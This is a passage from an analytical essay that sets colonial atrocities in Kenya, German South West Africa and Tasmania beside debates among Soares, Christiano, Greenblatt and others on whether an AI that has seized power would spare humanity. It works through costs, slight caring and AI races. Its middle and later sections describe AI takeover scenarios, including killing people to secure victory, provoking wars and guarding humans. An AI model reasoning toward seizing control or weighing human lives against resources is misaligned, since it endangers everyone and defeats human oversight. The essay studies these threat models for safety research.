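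Enoch Powell, a Conservative, attacked his own side's position at about 1:15 a.m. He argued that the two Kenyan ministers had known the risk and should answer for it. One Conservative had called the dead men "sub-human", and Powell replied that this could not affect who was responsible for killing them. He also said Britain could not have one standard for Africa and another at home. But he declared Lennox-Boyd entirely blameless. The Spectator's *Westminster Commentary* (1959) named a few Conservatives who congratulated him and called the list a short roll of honour.

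Lennox-Boyd announced that one official would take charge of all the camps. Iain Macleod, who replaced him in October, released most of the remaining detainees and ended the Emergency in January 1960. He later said that Hola had convinced him Britain could not go on governing Africa by the old methods. Publicity had made the beatings politically damaging to ministers, though the detainees had no more power than before. In 2013, two years after McCombe let the claims go ahead, the British government expressed regret and agreed to pay £19.9 million to more than 5,000 Kenyans.

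### Hidden costs, or exceptions to the rule?

Fear counts as a cost of restraint if the ruler really expects to lose something by holding back. The expectation can be wrong, since rulers act on what they believe, and the same would go for an AI that saw humans as a threat. But almost any cruelty fits the cost rule if historians may assume afterwards that the ruler was afraid. Timing helps to check that assumption. Settlers in Tasmania and Kenya had good reason to be frightened while the fighting lasted. But Trotha issued his order after Waterberg, when the Herero were fleeing, and the dilution technique came after the Mau Mau fighters had lost. Tecklenburg's hope of deterring another revolt shows that some fear remained, but it is a weak reason for letting a third or more of the prisoners die. In Kenya, fear explains why officials first tolerated violence better than it explains why they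 later made it routine.

Hatred is the real exception to the comforting version of the rule, in which people are safe once sparing them costs little. Suppose that killing a people would lose a colony labour worth 10 million marks. Restraint then costs minus 10 million, because the colony is better off sparing them. A government indifferent to them has a V of zero, which is higher than that cost, so it leaves them alone. A government kills them only if its V is below minus 10 million, which means that it would pay more than 10 million marks to be rid of them. The inequality still describes such a government's behaviour, but lowering the cost of restraint a little further would not save anyone.

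Historians dispute how much of the Herero's destruction came from hatred. Isabel Hull attributes it mainly to the German army's organisation and the difficulties it met in the field. Zimmerer objects that she leaves out ideology, and that Trotha had rejected Leutwein's arguments before the battle at Waterberg. Trotha also wrote that he would annihilate the rebellious tribes "with rivers of blood", so Zimmerer is probably right about him. Hull's account may better explain why so many other officers went along. The treasury in Berlin paid for the war and the settlers lost the workers, so even a mild wish to destroy the Herero could have been enough for Trotha.

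Restraint can have a hidden cost, because a government has to pay to supervise local agents who would otherwise go beyond their orders. In Tasmania that would have meant policing stockmen across a large, thinly settled frontier when many of the colonists available to serve as police were themselves convicts. The excuse is much weaker in the other two cases. Trotha said the Kaiser had told him to crush the revolt by whatever means he chose, and Berlin knew his reputation when it appointed him. British government lawyers argued in 2011 that the colonial administration alone had been liable for the camps in Kenya. But the Mail & Guardian also reports that Lennox-Boyd received Griffith-Jones's memorandum in June 1957. Nation's *Horrors of Hola detention camp* quotes an official who showed Macleod his record of cover-ups, including unauthorised beatings that he had tolerated on Baring's advice.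 A government that could remove the chairman of a settlement board in a day could also have disciplined its prison officers.

Neglect also partly reflects a hidden cost, because keeping captives healthy takes officials' attention as well as food, and they have other work. Robinson did not know how to stop people dying at Wybalenna, and more money might not have helped him find out. On Shark Island the remedy was obvious. Missionaries asked the army to move the prisoners to the mainland, where the climate was milder. The regional commander, Berthold von Deimling, reportedly answered that no Nama would leave the island alive while he was in charge, which is closer to hatred than to neglect. In April 1907 a new commander, Ludwig von Estorff, ordered the move. He had promised some of the prisoners better treatment when they surrendered, and he felt that his honour as an officer was at stake.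 The death rate fell sharply at once.

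## How little would it cost an AI to spare humanity?

Trotha set out to destroy the Herero, but an AI could wipe out humanity without wanting to. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He assumes an AI completely indifferent to people and powerful enough to ignore their wishes.

Whatever such an AI is trying to do, it can probably do more of it with more energy. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the AI has a reason to surround it with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). The Earth would then freeze. The AI could also burn plants and animals for energy. They would supply far less than the Sun, but Soares argues that the AI can take both. The smaller source is worth having as long as it yields more energy than it takes to collect.

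He adds that people who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might build another that could threaten the first. Killing them may be easier than watching them indefinitely.

### Why a low cost is not enough

People often reply that an AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, estimated how much sunlight the AI would give up by doing so. The Earth's share of the Sun's light is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of its orbit, or πr²/(4πd²). This is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would lose that share of its energy. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't necessarily hand over the money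 just because he would never miss it.

In the cost rule, C is then tiny but above zero, and V is exactly zero for an indifferent AI. The AI therefore takes the sunlight, and would do so even if C were a thousand times smaller.

Arnault has another reason to refuse, which weakens the comparison. Giving $77 to each of the world's eight billion people would cost more than $600 billion, over three times his fortune, whereas only one Earth needs sunlight. Arnault also gives large sums to causes he has chosen. But Yudkowsky claims only that Arnault gives when he wants to, and that his wealth does not make him want to. That is a good answer to people who expect an AI to spare Earth only because the solar system is so large.

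An AI might gain more by taking people's resources than by trading with them. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it leaves out the option of taking the other country's land. If people living on $77 worth of sunlight could make goods that an AI valued at $5, the AI would do better to keep the sunlight for itself. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after people began to drive cars. Horses that are no longer useful are kept alive because some people like them. Leutwein could at least tell Berlin that the colony needed Herero workers, but nobody could make that argument for people whom an AI can replace with machines.

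### What would an AI gain by killing people?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, complained in a comment under Soares's post that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year in total. A billionth would be $100,000 a year, or about a thousandth of a cent per person. Soares did not dispute these figures in his reply, but said that his post was about an AI that did not care at all. The two men therefore disagree much more about whether an AI would care than about how much it would give up by caring.

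Christiano did not show how he reached his range, but some rough arithmetic supports it. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that something leaving Earth at the speed of light could still reach about 20 billion galaxies, which contain at least 10²¹ stars in total. An AI that spread that far could leave people the Sun and give up only about one part in 10²⁰ of the starlight available to it.

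An AI would gain even less from burning the Earth's plants and animals. Soares recalled that a square metre of living things holds about ten times the energy that a square metre of solar collectors gets in a day, though he warned that he had not checked this for years. If he is right, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in ten days. That might be useful to an AI confined to the Earth, but one with a Dyson sphere would collect the same amount in less than a thousandth of a second.

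An AI already secure in its power would also need few resources to guard people so that they could not build a rival. Another commenter suggested assigning several AI police to every human. If each person's guards, food and housing used a megawatt, ten thousand times the roughly 100 watts a human body runs on, eight billion people would need about one part in 50 billion of the output of one star.

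### The cost of waiting

Christiano thought people were more likely to die from the side effects of rapid industrial growth than from a Dyson sphere. An AI's factories could build more factories, and nearly all the energy they used would end up as heat. Ord puts humanity's present energy use at about 12 trillion watts and the sunlight reaching the Earth at about 200,000 trillion watts, some 17,000 times as much. An industry that started at our level of energy use would match the sunlight after about fourteen doublings. The Earth would then have to shed at least twice as much heat as it does now, which would make it far too hot for people.

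To keep the Earth livable, an AI would have to stop well short of that and continue building in space, which would take longer. Suppose this temporarily left it with a thousandth of the industry it could otherwise have had. Catching up would take ten doublings, which is a month if its industry doubled every three days and ten months if it doubled every month. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thought it should be only hours or days if AI advances much faster, as Soares's institute expects.

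Delay costs more than sunlight because it affects everything the AI could ever reach. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and it carries distant galaxies away until even light leaving here can no longer catch them. The region still within reach is a sphere with a radius r of about 16.5 billion light years, and Ord calculates that the radius shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so for a small change the volume V shrinks by three times the proportion that the radius does:

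ΔV / V ≈ 3 × Δr / r = 3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. A month's delay would lose a twelfth of that, one part in 60 billion, or about a quarter of a galaxy. Both figures fall within Christiano's range. Losing a billionth would take a delay of about five years, and losing a trillionth would take less than two days.

These proportions would be nearly the same for slower spacecraft. At a tenth of the speed of light, an AI could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but it would lose about the same share of that matter with each year of waiting. Stars would also burn fuel that the AI might have used. A year is about a ten-billionth of the Sun's lifetime, so this might increase the loss by roughly half for an AI that ran on starlight. Ord points out that dropping matter into black holes could release far more energy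 than stars do, so the lost starlight would matter little to an AI that managed this.

The calculation also depends on the standard theory of cosmology, in which dark energy of constant density makes the universe's expansion accelerate. Ord warns that this is not settled. If the expansion is not accelerating, there may be no limit to how many galaxies an AI could eventually reach, and it would lose less by waiting. If dark energy is growing stronger, the expansion could one day tear everything apart, and the AI would have more reason to hurry.

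Ord saw little need for human civilisation to rush. He estimated that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster, or a successful launch more likely, by even one part in 5 billion. An AI that reasoned the same way would wait a month to spare humanity if it valued human survival at more than one part in 60 billion of its resources, though an AI racing a rival could lose far more than that in a month.

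### Earth, shelters or uploads

How much an AI would have to give up also depends on what counts as sparing people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, ranks three ways of sparing them by how much each would take from the AI. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He gives some estimates as shares of the AI's long-run resources and others as delays, and the table uses Ord's rate to convert between them.

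| What the AI preserves | Likely share of its resources | Equivalent delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Earth, without catastrophic damage | Less than one part in a billion | Less than five years |
| People's bodies, in shelters if necessary | Less than one part in 60 billion | Less than a month |
| Only uploads, which are computer emulations of people's brains | About one part in a trillion, or less | Two days or less |

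People on a preserved Earth could stay in their homes and go on farming, with forests and seas around them. They would have no power over the AI, and it could change its mind. If the AI's collectors circled the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, it would have to leave a gap for sunlight and also direct the collectors' heat away from the Earth. The collectors would give off the energy they used as heat, and the Earth would otherwise receive about as much of this heat as it now receives sunlight.

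People in shelters would survive but lose almost everything else. The AI could boil the oceans and destroy all other life outside, as Greenblatt notes, while supplying the people inside with air, water and food. The nearest case among human rulers is the settlement on Flinders Island, where most of the people died despite being given rations and cottages. An AI would probably know how to prevent such deaths. But Greenblatt's estimate covers only keeping people alive, and a life worth having might take more room and more of the AI's attention.

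Uploading people would take fewer resources than keeping their bodies alive, because uploads need no food or air. An AI could scan everyone's brain, store the scans and run them as emulations once it had computers to spare. Nobody can yet upload a person, and philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the same person or just a copy with the same memories. If the scan destroyed the brain, anyone who thinks the upload is just a copy would regard the scan as death.

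Some of the disagreement about whether humanity would survive an AI takeover is about what counts as survival. Greenblatt counts an upload as survival if the person consented or would accept it on reflection. Otherwise he counts it as death, for instance if the person would strongly dislike what happened afterwards. Uploading, the option that takes the fewest resources, therefore spares only people who would accept it. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states to sell to aliens, but he would still say that it had killed them.

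The differences in how much an AI would have to give up matter most if it cares very little about humans. An AI willing to give up one part in 100 billion of its resources could upload everyone within that limit, but would not accept a month's delay to keep their bodies alive.

### Compared with what human rulers gave up

Britain's campaign against the slave trade took about 1.78% of national income a year, by Kaufmann and Pape's estimate. An AI would have to delay its expansion by about 90 million years to lose as large a share of everything it could ever have. A month's delay would lose it about a billionth of Britain's share. Even a year's delay would lose it less than a billionth of everything it could have, while the cheapest part of Britain's campaign, the 0.05% spent on patrols, diplomacy and courts, was half a million times a billionth. The comparison is loose because Britain's figure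 is a share of yearly income over sixty years, not of everything it could ever have, but the gap is far too wide for this difference to close it.

A smaller sacrifice was too much for the British government in Kenya. It would not replace 1,000 acres at Kakamega, about seven millionths of the colony's land, though that is still some 400,000 times the share an AI would lose through a month's delay. But delay probably worried ministers more than land did, and time is also the main thing an AI would lose by sparing people. An AI in a hurry might judge a month's delay by what it could build in that month, rather than by how small a part of the time ahead it is.

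## Would slight caring be enough to make an AI pay that cost?

Christiano and Soares both think an AI takeover would be extremely dangerous, but for different reasons. In comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than 99%. He has also said that this danger comes mostly from fighting, rivalry among AIs and other causes, and less from AIs that care nothing for people. Soares doubts that an AI would care about people in a way that kept them alive. They debated this at length under another of Soares's posts, and commenters resumed the debate under Greenblatt's notes.

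### Would an AI care at all?

Christiano used "kindness" narrowly, to mean the share of its resources that an agent uses to help whatever weaker agents happen to exist get what they want. He considered only tiny shares, enough for a trivial effort but not for a big sacrifice. He left aside AIs that hate people or want something people could not survive.

He argued that humans are kind in this sense. They kill cows when they gain from it, but they also care a little about what the cows want. He thought humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of weak agents. He read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Humans were his only example of a smart mind, so he found it strange to be so confident that AIs would be a million times less kind.

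The millionth is a guess. Eating meat doesn't show that people care less than that about farm animals, because most people would give up far more than a millionth of their income to keep eating it.

Christiano also thought messy preferences make some kindness likely. Suppose a mind has 1,000 separate motives, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000 motives, it is over 99%. This works only if the motives arise independently, because a thousand variations on one motive give hardly more chance of kindness than one. A kind motive would also have to last, but Christiano thought neither evolution nor training would select strongly against a motive that disadvantages its owner so little.

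His third reason was that developers train a language model to predict text people wrote, then reward it for answers people like. So the model imitates beings who are somewhat kind, in a setting that rewards kindness. Human ancestors, by contrast, often gained by being unkind, yet their descendants still turned out somewhat kind.

Yudkowsky expects very little kindness in AIs because he attributes human kindness to a history that AIs don't share. Our ancestors traded favours, lived mostly among allies, could not track exactly who was related to whom, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano summarised this view as saying that evolved aliens might have a 5% chance of being kind and AIs practically none. But he thought a long list of causes made kindness in AIs more likely. If ten separate things each made humans a bit kinder, other minds probably have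 some such causes of their own, and the sum of many small influences varies less than a single large one.

Another worry is that people single out kindness because humans happen to have it, and then treat this human quirk as universal. Christiano agreed that it would be a mistake to expect AIs to like art just because humans do. But he said kindness is different, because any creatures about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind to them, even if they were not kind themselves.

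In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in reply that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because many different motives could make it act that way during training. They accept that humans pick up small preferences from almost any idea they meet. For example, they expect at least one reader of the book's story about aliens and their nests to carry forty-one stones into the house to prove a point. But they suspect that this tendency is peculiar to humans, and perhaps connected with peer pressure. Even if a young AI picked up a preference for free people getting what they want, they mostly would not expect it to last once the AI began to reflect on and change itself.

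Yudkowsky compares training to evolution, which shaped people to seek rich food and sex, and people now make ice cream and condoms. Rewarding an AI for kindness might likewise give it a taste for something that only resembled kindness in training. Christiano answers that human kindness came from similar but weaker pressures, yet people still care about strangers and animals their ancestors never met.

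Christiano found one argument for pessimism persuasive. Evolution formed human motives when our ancestors were not very clever, and if it had kept working on us as we got smarter, it might have removed our kindness. Developers keep training AIs as the AIs get smarter. Christiano thought this would matter only if kindness put an AI at a disadvantage in training. He agreed that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability.

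Soares and Yudkowsky also think that slight caring would be almost as hard to instil as full alignment, meaning an AI that wants what its developers intended. They write that an AI has to care about people in precisely the right way to give them anything. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research argued that if an AI had a decent chance of respecting the preferences of existing beings, the alignment problem would be 90% solved. Another asked why developers who could make an AI care slightly could not make it care more. But Greenblatt thinks ordinary commercial training is reasonably likely to produce such a small preference without special effort.

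Getting an AI to care about the right thing may be the hardest part of achieving either full alignment or slight caring, but the amount of caring matters too. Only full alignment requires the AI's concern for people to outweigh everything else it wants, including power. Plenty of colonial officials cared slightly about their subjects, and reformers found it very hard to make them care more. So an AI could care slightly about people even if its developers were far from achieving full alignment.

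Christiano accepted that the arguments against kindness might lower its probability to 50% or somewhat less, but he thought a figure near zero was absurd. His argument against a figure near zero is good, but it is a much weaker argument for any particular number, because one species is very little evidence and nobody knows how many independent motives an advanced AI would have.

### Caring in the wrong way

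Soares preferred to call Christiano's trait "pseudokindness", because "kindness" has too many associations. A pseudokind agent devotes some share of its resources to satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents. Soares agreed that people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on this in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would find that way.

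People say they want one thing, choose another, and might want a third if they had years to think about it. An AI that granted wishes within a budget might leave only the most careful people alive and well. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences meant letting the baby grow up. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* gives other examples, such as an AI that holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or fulfils their wishes for revenge along with their kinder ones. An AI might also count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these outcomes, but use them to argue that few of the many ways to care slightly about people would turn out well.

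The British government cared in the wrong way about the people it sent to Flinders Island. Robinson tried to turn them into Christian villagers, but they wanted the government to treat them as a free people who had made an agreement. Officials could understand that, but they still put their own idea of help first.

Christiano replied that most people who want to help some creatures will try something else if the creatures hate the proposed help. He imagined a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe and let them get on with their lives. Another fears humans will have strong opinions about how they should live and will change them in ways as bad as murder. Christiano thought this fear was mostly misplaced. He made an exception for some utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total well-being and might impose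 an improvement that the creatures dreaded.

Soares worried less about help that people would refuse than that they might agree to every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He pointed out that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some would commit to them for ever if they had the power. To avoid this, an AI might need to work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, which Yudkowsky calls their extrapolated volition. Soares doubted that many AIs would care about that. Christiano answered that an AI doesn't have to meet that standard to avoid killing everyone. Another commenter added that someone afraid of ruining an alien society with gifts could just leave it alone.

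Christiano has the stronger argument here if the question is only whether people survive. People are still alive in most of the bad outcomes on Soares's list. The wish not to die is also simple and very widespread, so almost any method of reading people's preferences should detect it. The exchange made Soares think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and warp them to suit itself, but he still guessed that they would end up dead and was unsure whether the probability of that was above 90%.

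### Something the AI likes better than people

An AI could also care about something close to humanity but prefer an improved version. Soares said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping the fish become creatures that understood friendship. Likewise, an AI that set aside a trillionth of its resources for humanlike minds might use all of that share for minds it liked better than ours.

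The fact that sparing people would take few resources does not make the AI more likely to do it in this case. The AI has already decided to use those resources, and keeping actual humans means giving up the improved ones it could have had instead. That loss is part of C in the cost rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even people who love wild nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change some things about us too. One commenter guessed that a language model's ideal person might be a mind better than ours at producing internet text. A reader on Redwood Research's site expected that if any effect of human-related training survived a takeover, the result would nearly always be crude simulated people who praised the AI constantly.

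Christiano thinks people care about the particular cows that exist and would not be satisfied if someone replaced them with objects of an ideal cow shape, just as someone who loves a dog does not swap it for a better-bred one. Greenblatt asked whether humans would do anything as bad as killing to aliens who were content to live on their own planet, and he thought it reasonably plausible that humans would respect the aliens' wishes. But a commenter on his notes said he might upload the aliens regardless of their wishes, because computers could hold many more minds. Another suspected that on reflection he would prefer a universe without biological humans. So even humans disagree about whether the creatures that exist should come before better ones.

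Slight preferences could also be cruel. A commenter asked Christiano why an AI that can have a trillionth of kindness could not also have a trillionth of a desire to watch its enemies suffer. Christiano agreed that an AI might want things for people that they would not want for themselves. But he thought training would push AIs towards spite far less than evolution had pushed humans, because he could not see what an AI would gain from spite during training. The commenter suggested that spite might come from training AIs against each other or from a clumsy attempt to teach them justice.

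### Peaches and apples

Suppose an AI does care about the people who exist, and in a way they could accept. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes argued that it might still give them nothing. He imagined valuing peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. He would then eat only peaches, rather than make one purchase in a hundred an apple. Even if he wanted some variety, he might be content with his five favourite fruits and never buy the tenth.

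A galaxy may be only a billionth of what an AI can reach, but it still has a hundred billion stars. The commenter thought Greenblatt had tacitly assumed that the AI would value each extra galaxy much less as it acquired more, and so would hardly miss one. He did not think an AI would be like that by default.

He also argued that a slight preference might disappear over a long plan. Suppose an AI picks its actions partly at random, choosing those it prefers more often, and would choose to preserve the Earth 1% of the time if it decided only once. If preserving the Earth takes three separate decisions, and the AI chooses afresh with the same 1% chance each time, the chance that it preserves the Earth is 0.01³, or one in a million. An AI that stuck to its plans would not have this problem, but the example shows why a model's quick answer may be a poor guide to what it would do over years.

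Greenblatt replied that the man with the peaches has only a slight preference for apples to exist. He defined slight caring as being willing to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources on something. Some people would give a cause a fixed fraction of their money however rich they turned out to be, while others would give up a certain amount of other goods for it, so the fraction falls as they get richer. Greenblatt predicted that AIs might care about humans in the first way. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

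This reply is correct, but partly by definition, since an AI that will spend a billionth of its resources on people will spare them if that is enough. The remaining question is how likely an AI is to care in that way, and the small share of resources needed to spare people is no evidence about that.

### A fixed share or a fixed price

An agent with proportional caring spends a fixed share of its resources on what it cares about, however rich it becomes. With fixed-value caring, the agent treats what it cares about as worth a set amount of other goods, so it will give that up for a large enough gain elsewhere.

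Suppose an AI controls R stars, spends h of them on humans and uses the rest for its other aims. Let its utility U, a score for how much it likes an outcome, depend on the logarithms of both amounts:

U = a ln h + (1 − a) ln(R − h)

With logarithms, going from 10 stars to 20 is worth as much as going from 10 billion to 20 billion. The AI does best when moving one more star to humans would gain exactly as much as it lost elsewhere:

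a / h = (1 − a) / (R − h), which gives h = aR

It spends the share a on humans whatever the value of R. If a is a millionth, humans get a millionth of everything.

Now suppose that the AI values every star equally, however many it has, and that a star spent on humans is worth w times as much to it as a star spent on anything else:

U = wh + (R − h) = R + (w − 1)h

If w is less than 1, every star given to humans lowers U, so the AI gives them none. If w is more than 1, it gives them every star. No value of w makes it give them only a small share.

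Sparing the Earth is all or nothing, though. An AI with linear utility might value the Earth's survival at B stars, and it would then spare the Earth if doing so lost it fewer than B stars. Suppose sparing the Earth loses the AI a billionth of whatever it can reach, mainly through delay. The table compares an AI that values the Earth at 1,000 stars with one that devotes a millionth of its resources to humans.

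| Stars within reach | Stars lost by sparing the Earth | AI that values the Earth at 1,000 stars | AI that devotes a millionth to humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹¹, about one galaxy | 100 | Spares it | Spares it, with a budget of 100,000 stars |
| 10¹³ | 10,000 | Refuses | Spares it, with a budget of 10 million stars |
| 10²⁰ | 100 billion | Refuses | Spares it, with a budget of 100 trillion stars |

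The fixed-value AI cares equally about the Earth in every row. It refuses once it can reach more than 10¹² stars, because it would then lose more than 1,000 of them to a delay. Greater wealth makes this AI more dangerous, although people often expect a rich AI to be generous. The fixed-value AI resembles the government in the railway example, which took a people's land once the land became valuable enough.

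The reader on Redwood Research's site illustrated fixed-value caring with an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses for itself. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for the AI as losing 8 million stars. The reader thought such an AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive, but would give them nothing beyond what they needed. But if 10²⁰ stars are at stake and delay loses them at Ord's rate, the AI would accept a delay of only about three and a half hours. To accept a month, it would have to value each person at about a fifth of a star, roughly 200 times as much as in the example.

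An AI could choose to spare the Earth even if extra stars lost value to it more slowly than under logarithmic utility. Suppose its utility from stars is the square root of the number it has. Losing 10¹¹ stars out of 10²⁰ would lower that utility by only 5, which is the utility of its first 25 stars. The AI would therefore spare the Earth if it valued the Earth more than those 25 stars. The commenter was right that Greenblatt's conclusion is easier to reach if extra galaxies are worth less and less to the AI, but their value need not fall very fast.

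A fixed share can also arise without any such decline. Christiano suggested thinking of a mind as an economy of smaller agents with different aims. If one agent in a million is kind and each controls an equal share of the resources, the kind agent can spend its share on people, even though every agent has linear utility. But if the mind maximises the sum of all its aims, the kind agent may get nothing.

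### What each side has to assume

For slight caring to save people, the AI must care about the people who already exist, care in a way that wouldn't lead it to replace them, and value them at least as much as what it would give up to spare them. The failure of any one of these conditions is enough to expect extinction. If each independently had a 50% chance of holding, people would survive in one case out of eight.

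These steps are probably not independent. An AI that learned to care by imitating people might also learn to ask what others want, and to set a little aside for them without calculating how many stars it was giving up. An AI that reflected on its aims and reduced them to one quantity to maximise might lose all of these traits at once. So how much of the human pattern survives training and reflection matters more than how likely each step looks on its own.

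One commenter thought proportional caring was a good description of some common human behaviour and of minds made up of many smaller agents, but a bad fit for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward an AI for results. Another thought a powerful AI would have lost any human-like insensitivity to scale, because that insensitivity would badly damage its general abilities. But an AI can count stars accurately and still value each additional one less, so ability alone does not determine what it values. Greenblatt did not think it obvious that advanced minds would care only about the final arrangement of matter and count every bit of it equally, and neither side has shown what training produces.

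Estimates vary widely. Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough to use more than one part in 10 billion of its resources to keep humans alive. By Ord's rate, that share is equivalent to about six months' delay. Earlier in the same discussion, Greenblatt had said roughly 50% for slight kindness. Another commenter thought 25% was about the most anyone should say and would go much lower, and the reader on Redwood's site said 1%. These are all guesses, and they differ largely because each person has a different idea of what an AI's values would be like.

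An AI might also spare people because somebody paid it to, rather than because it cared about them. It might meet aliens who value human survival, or suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers will reward it for sparing people. It might also engage in acausal trade, which means bargaining with distant beings it can never contact by predicting what they would do in return. In the cost rule, payment lowers C and leaves V unchanged. Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 75% that trade would give AIs enough reason to keep humans alive, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody pays more for something else. The commenter who said 25% for caring objected that buyers might want very different things. Some might pay for a free humanity with its own star, but others might want a zoo, or prefer stored copies of people to a civilisation that had changed for millions of years. An AI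 that stored everyone's brain scans could sell to most of these buyers later without keeping anybody's body alive.

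## When would sparing humans stop being cheap for an AI?

Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth applies to an AI that has already won. Nobody can defeat it, no rival is gaining on it, and it can safely wait a month. But well before then, an AI might have to decide whether to kill people when sparing them could make it lose.

If leaving people alive lowered an AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, its expected loss would be a hundredth of everything it could ever have, about 600 million times what it would lose from a month's delay. An AI willing to give up to a millionth of its prospects to spare people would easily accept the delay, but it would kill everyone if that raised its chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points.

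### While the AI can still lose

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that an AI takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. He thinks a weaker AI is more likely to kill on a large scale, because it has fewer other ways to make sure of winning. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threat. He adds that it might also have no reliable way to make people harmless except by killing them.

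Greenblatt adds that an AI with most but not all of the power might kill people to keep what it had. Failed takeovers could also cause many deaths. If there were many rogue AIs in different situations, at least one would be more likely to benefit from something like a pandemic.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Once robots could keep its industry running, the commenter said, killing nearly everyone would simplify the rest of its plan. Another commenter feared that an AI would provoke a nuclear war, because nuclear weapons are more dangerous to people than to machines. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the commenter accepted that his own information was probably out of date.

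Killing people could also make a takeover harder. An AI might need human allies for a while, and mass killing would provoke a stronger response than gradually gaining influence would. Greenblatt cited AI 2027, an imagined scenario of rapid AI progress, in which killing people at the end barely improved the AI's chances and killing them earlier would not have helped. He also asked how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people rather than 30%.

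Colonists in Tasmania likewise did most of their killing while the clans could still fight, and the government fed the survivors after they surrendered.

### People who might build another AI

Soares worries that people might build a second superintelligence, and this worry applies even after the first has won, because clever people would try to evade any surveillance.

The commenter who proposed several AI police for each person added that the police could look after people's housing and control the local machinery. The AI would not have to invent anything, because the police would be copies of robots it was already using everywhere else. Christiano similarly thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to far below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

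This is a good answer for a secure AI that cares slightly about people, but an indifferent AI would still choose whichever option used fewer resources. The answer also doesn't cover the period just after a takeover, when the AI has beaten its human opponents but does not yet have robots everywhere. During that period, using robots to guard people would leave fewer to build factories. Still, training a powerful AI takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so an AI that seized the data centres and chip factories would remove much of the danger without killing anyone.

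The colonial government in Kenya policed the Kikuyu brutally, putting more than a million of them in guarded villages, so even a poor state could police a hostile population without exterminating it.

### AIs racing each other

Christiano thought the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover was conflict between powerful AIs. A delay of a few days to spare humans makes almost no difference to how much the AIs eventually have in total, but it can greatly change each one's share.

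Suppose two AIs have equally large industries that double every three days, and will eventually divide everything within reach in proportion to their size. One stops building for three days to move people into shelters. Its rival becomes twice as large as the first and stays that way, so the AI that stopped ends up with a third of everything instead of half, a loss of a sixth of the total. If both had stopped, they would together have lost only about one part in 600 billion, by Ord's rate. If one stopped for a month, its rival would become about a thousand times as large, and the AI that stopped would probably lose a war between them.

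So both AIs would do better to agree on a pause than to risk stopping alone. Greenblatt thinks a race could keep slight caring from protecting people only if the AIs cannot coordinate and sparing people would take a substantial share of any one AI's resources. If the AIs could make an agreement and verify it, one that cared slightly about people could propose a joint pause, and the other would lose almost nothing by accepting.

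Whether AIs could make such agreements is uncertain. One commenter under Soares's post expected them to divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another said coordination is hard for anyone, and saw no clear reason why AIs would deal with each other more easily than with people. Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, a race is less of a danger to people, whose survival would then depend on what that one AI wants.

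A few AIs could also force the rest to move faster. Greenblatt points out that even if some AIs had no interest in rapid industrial expansion, others might pursue it unless somebody stopped them. Governments had a similar problem with settlers who moved onto protected land without permission.

Another commenter compared rival AIs to colonial powers, which constantly fought each other but still conquered other peoples. The war over the New Laws in Peru likewise ended with the encomenderos keeping their grants of Indians.

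### Impatience and neglect

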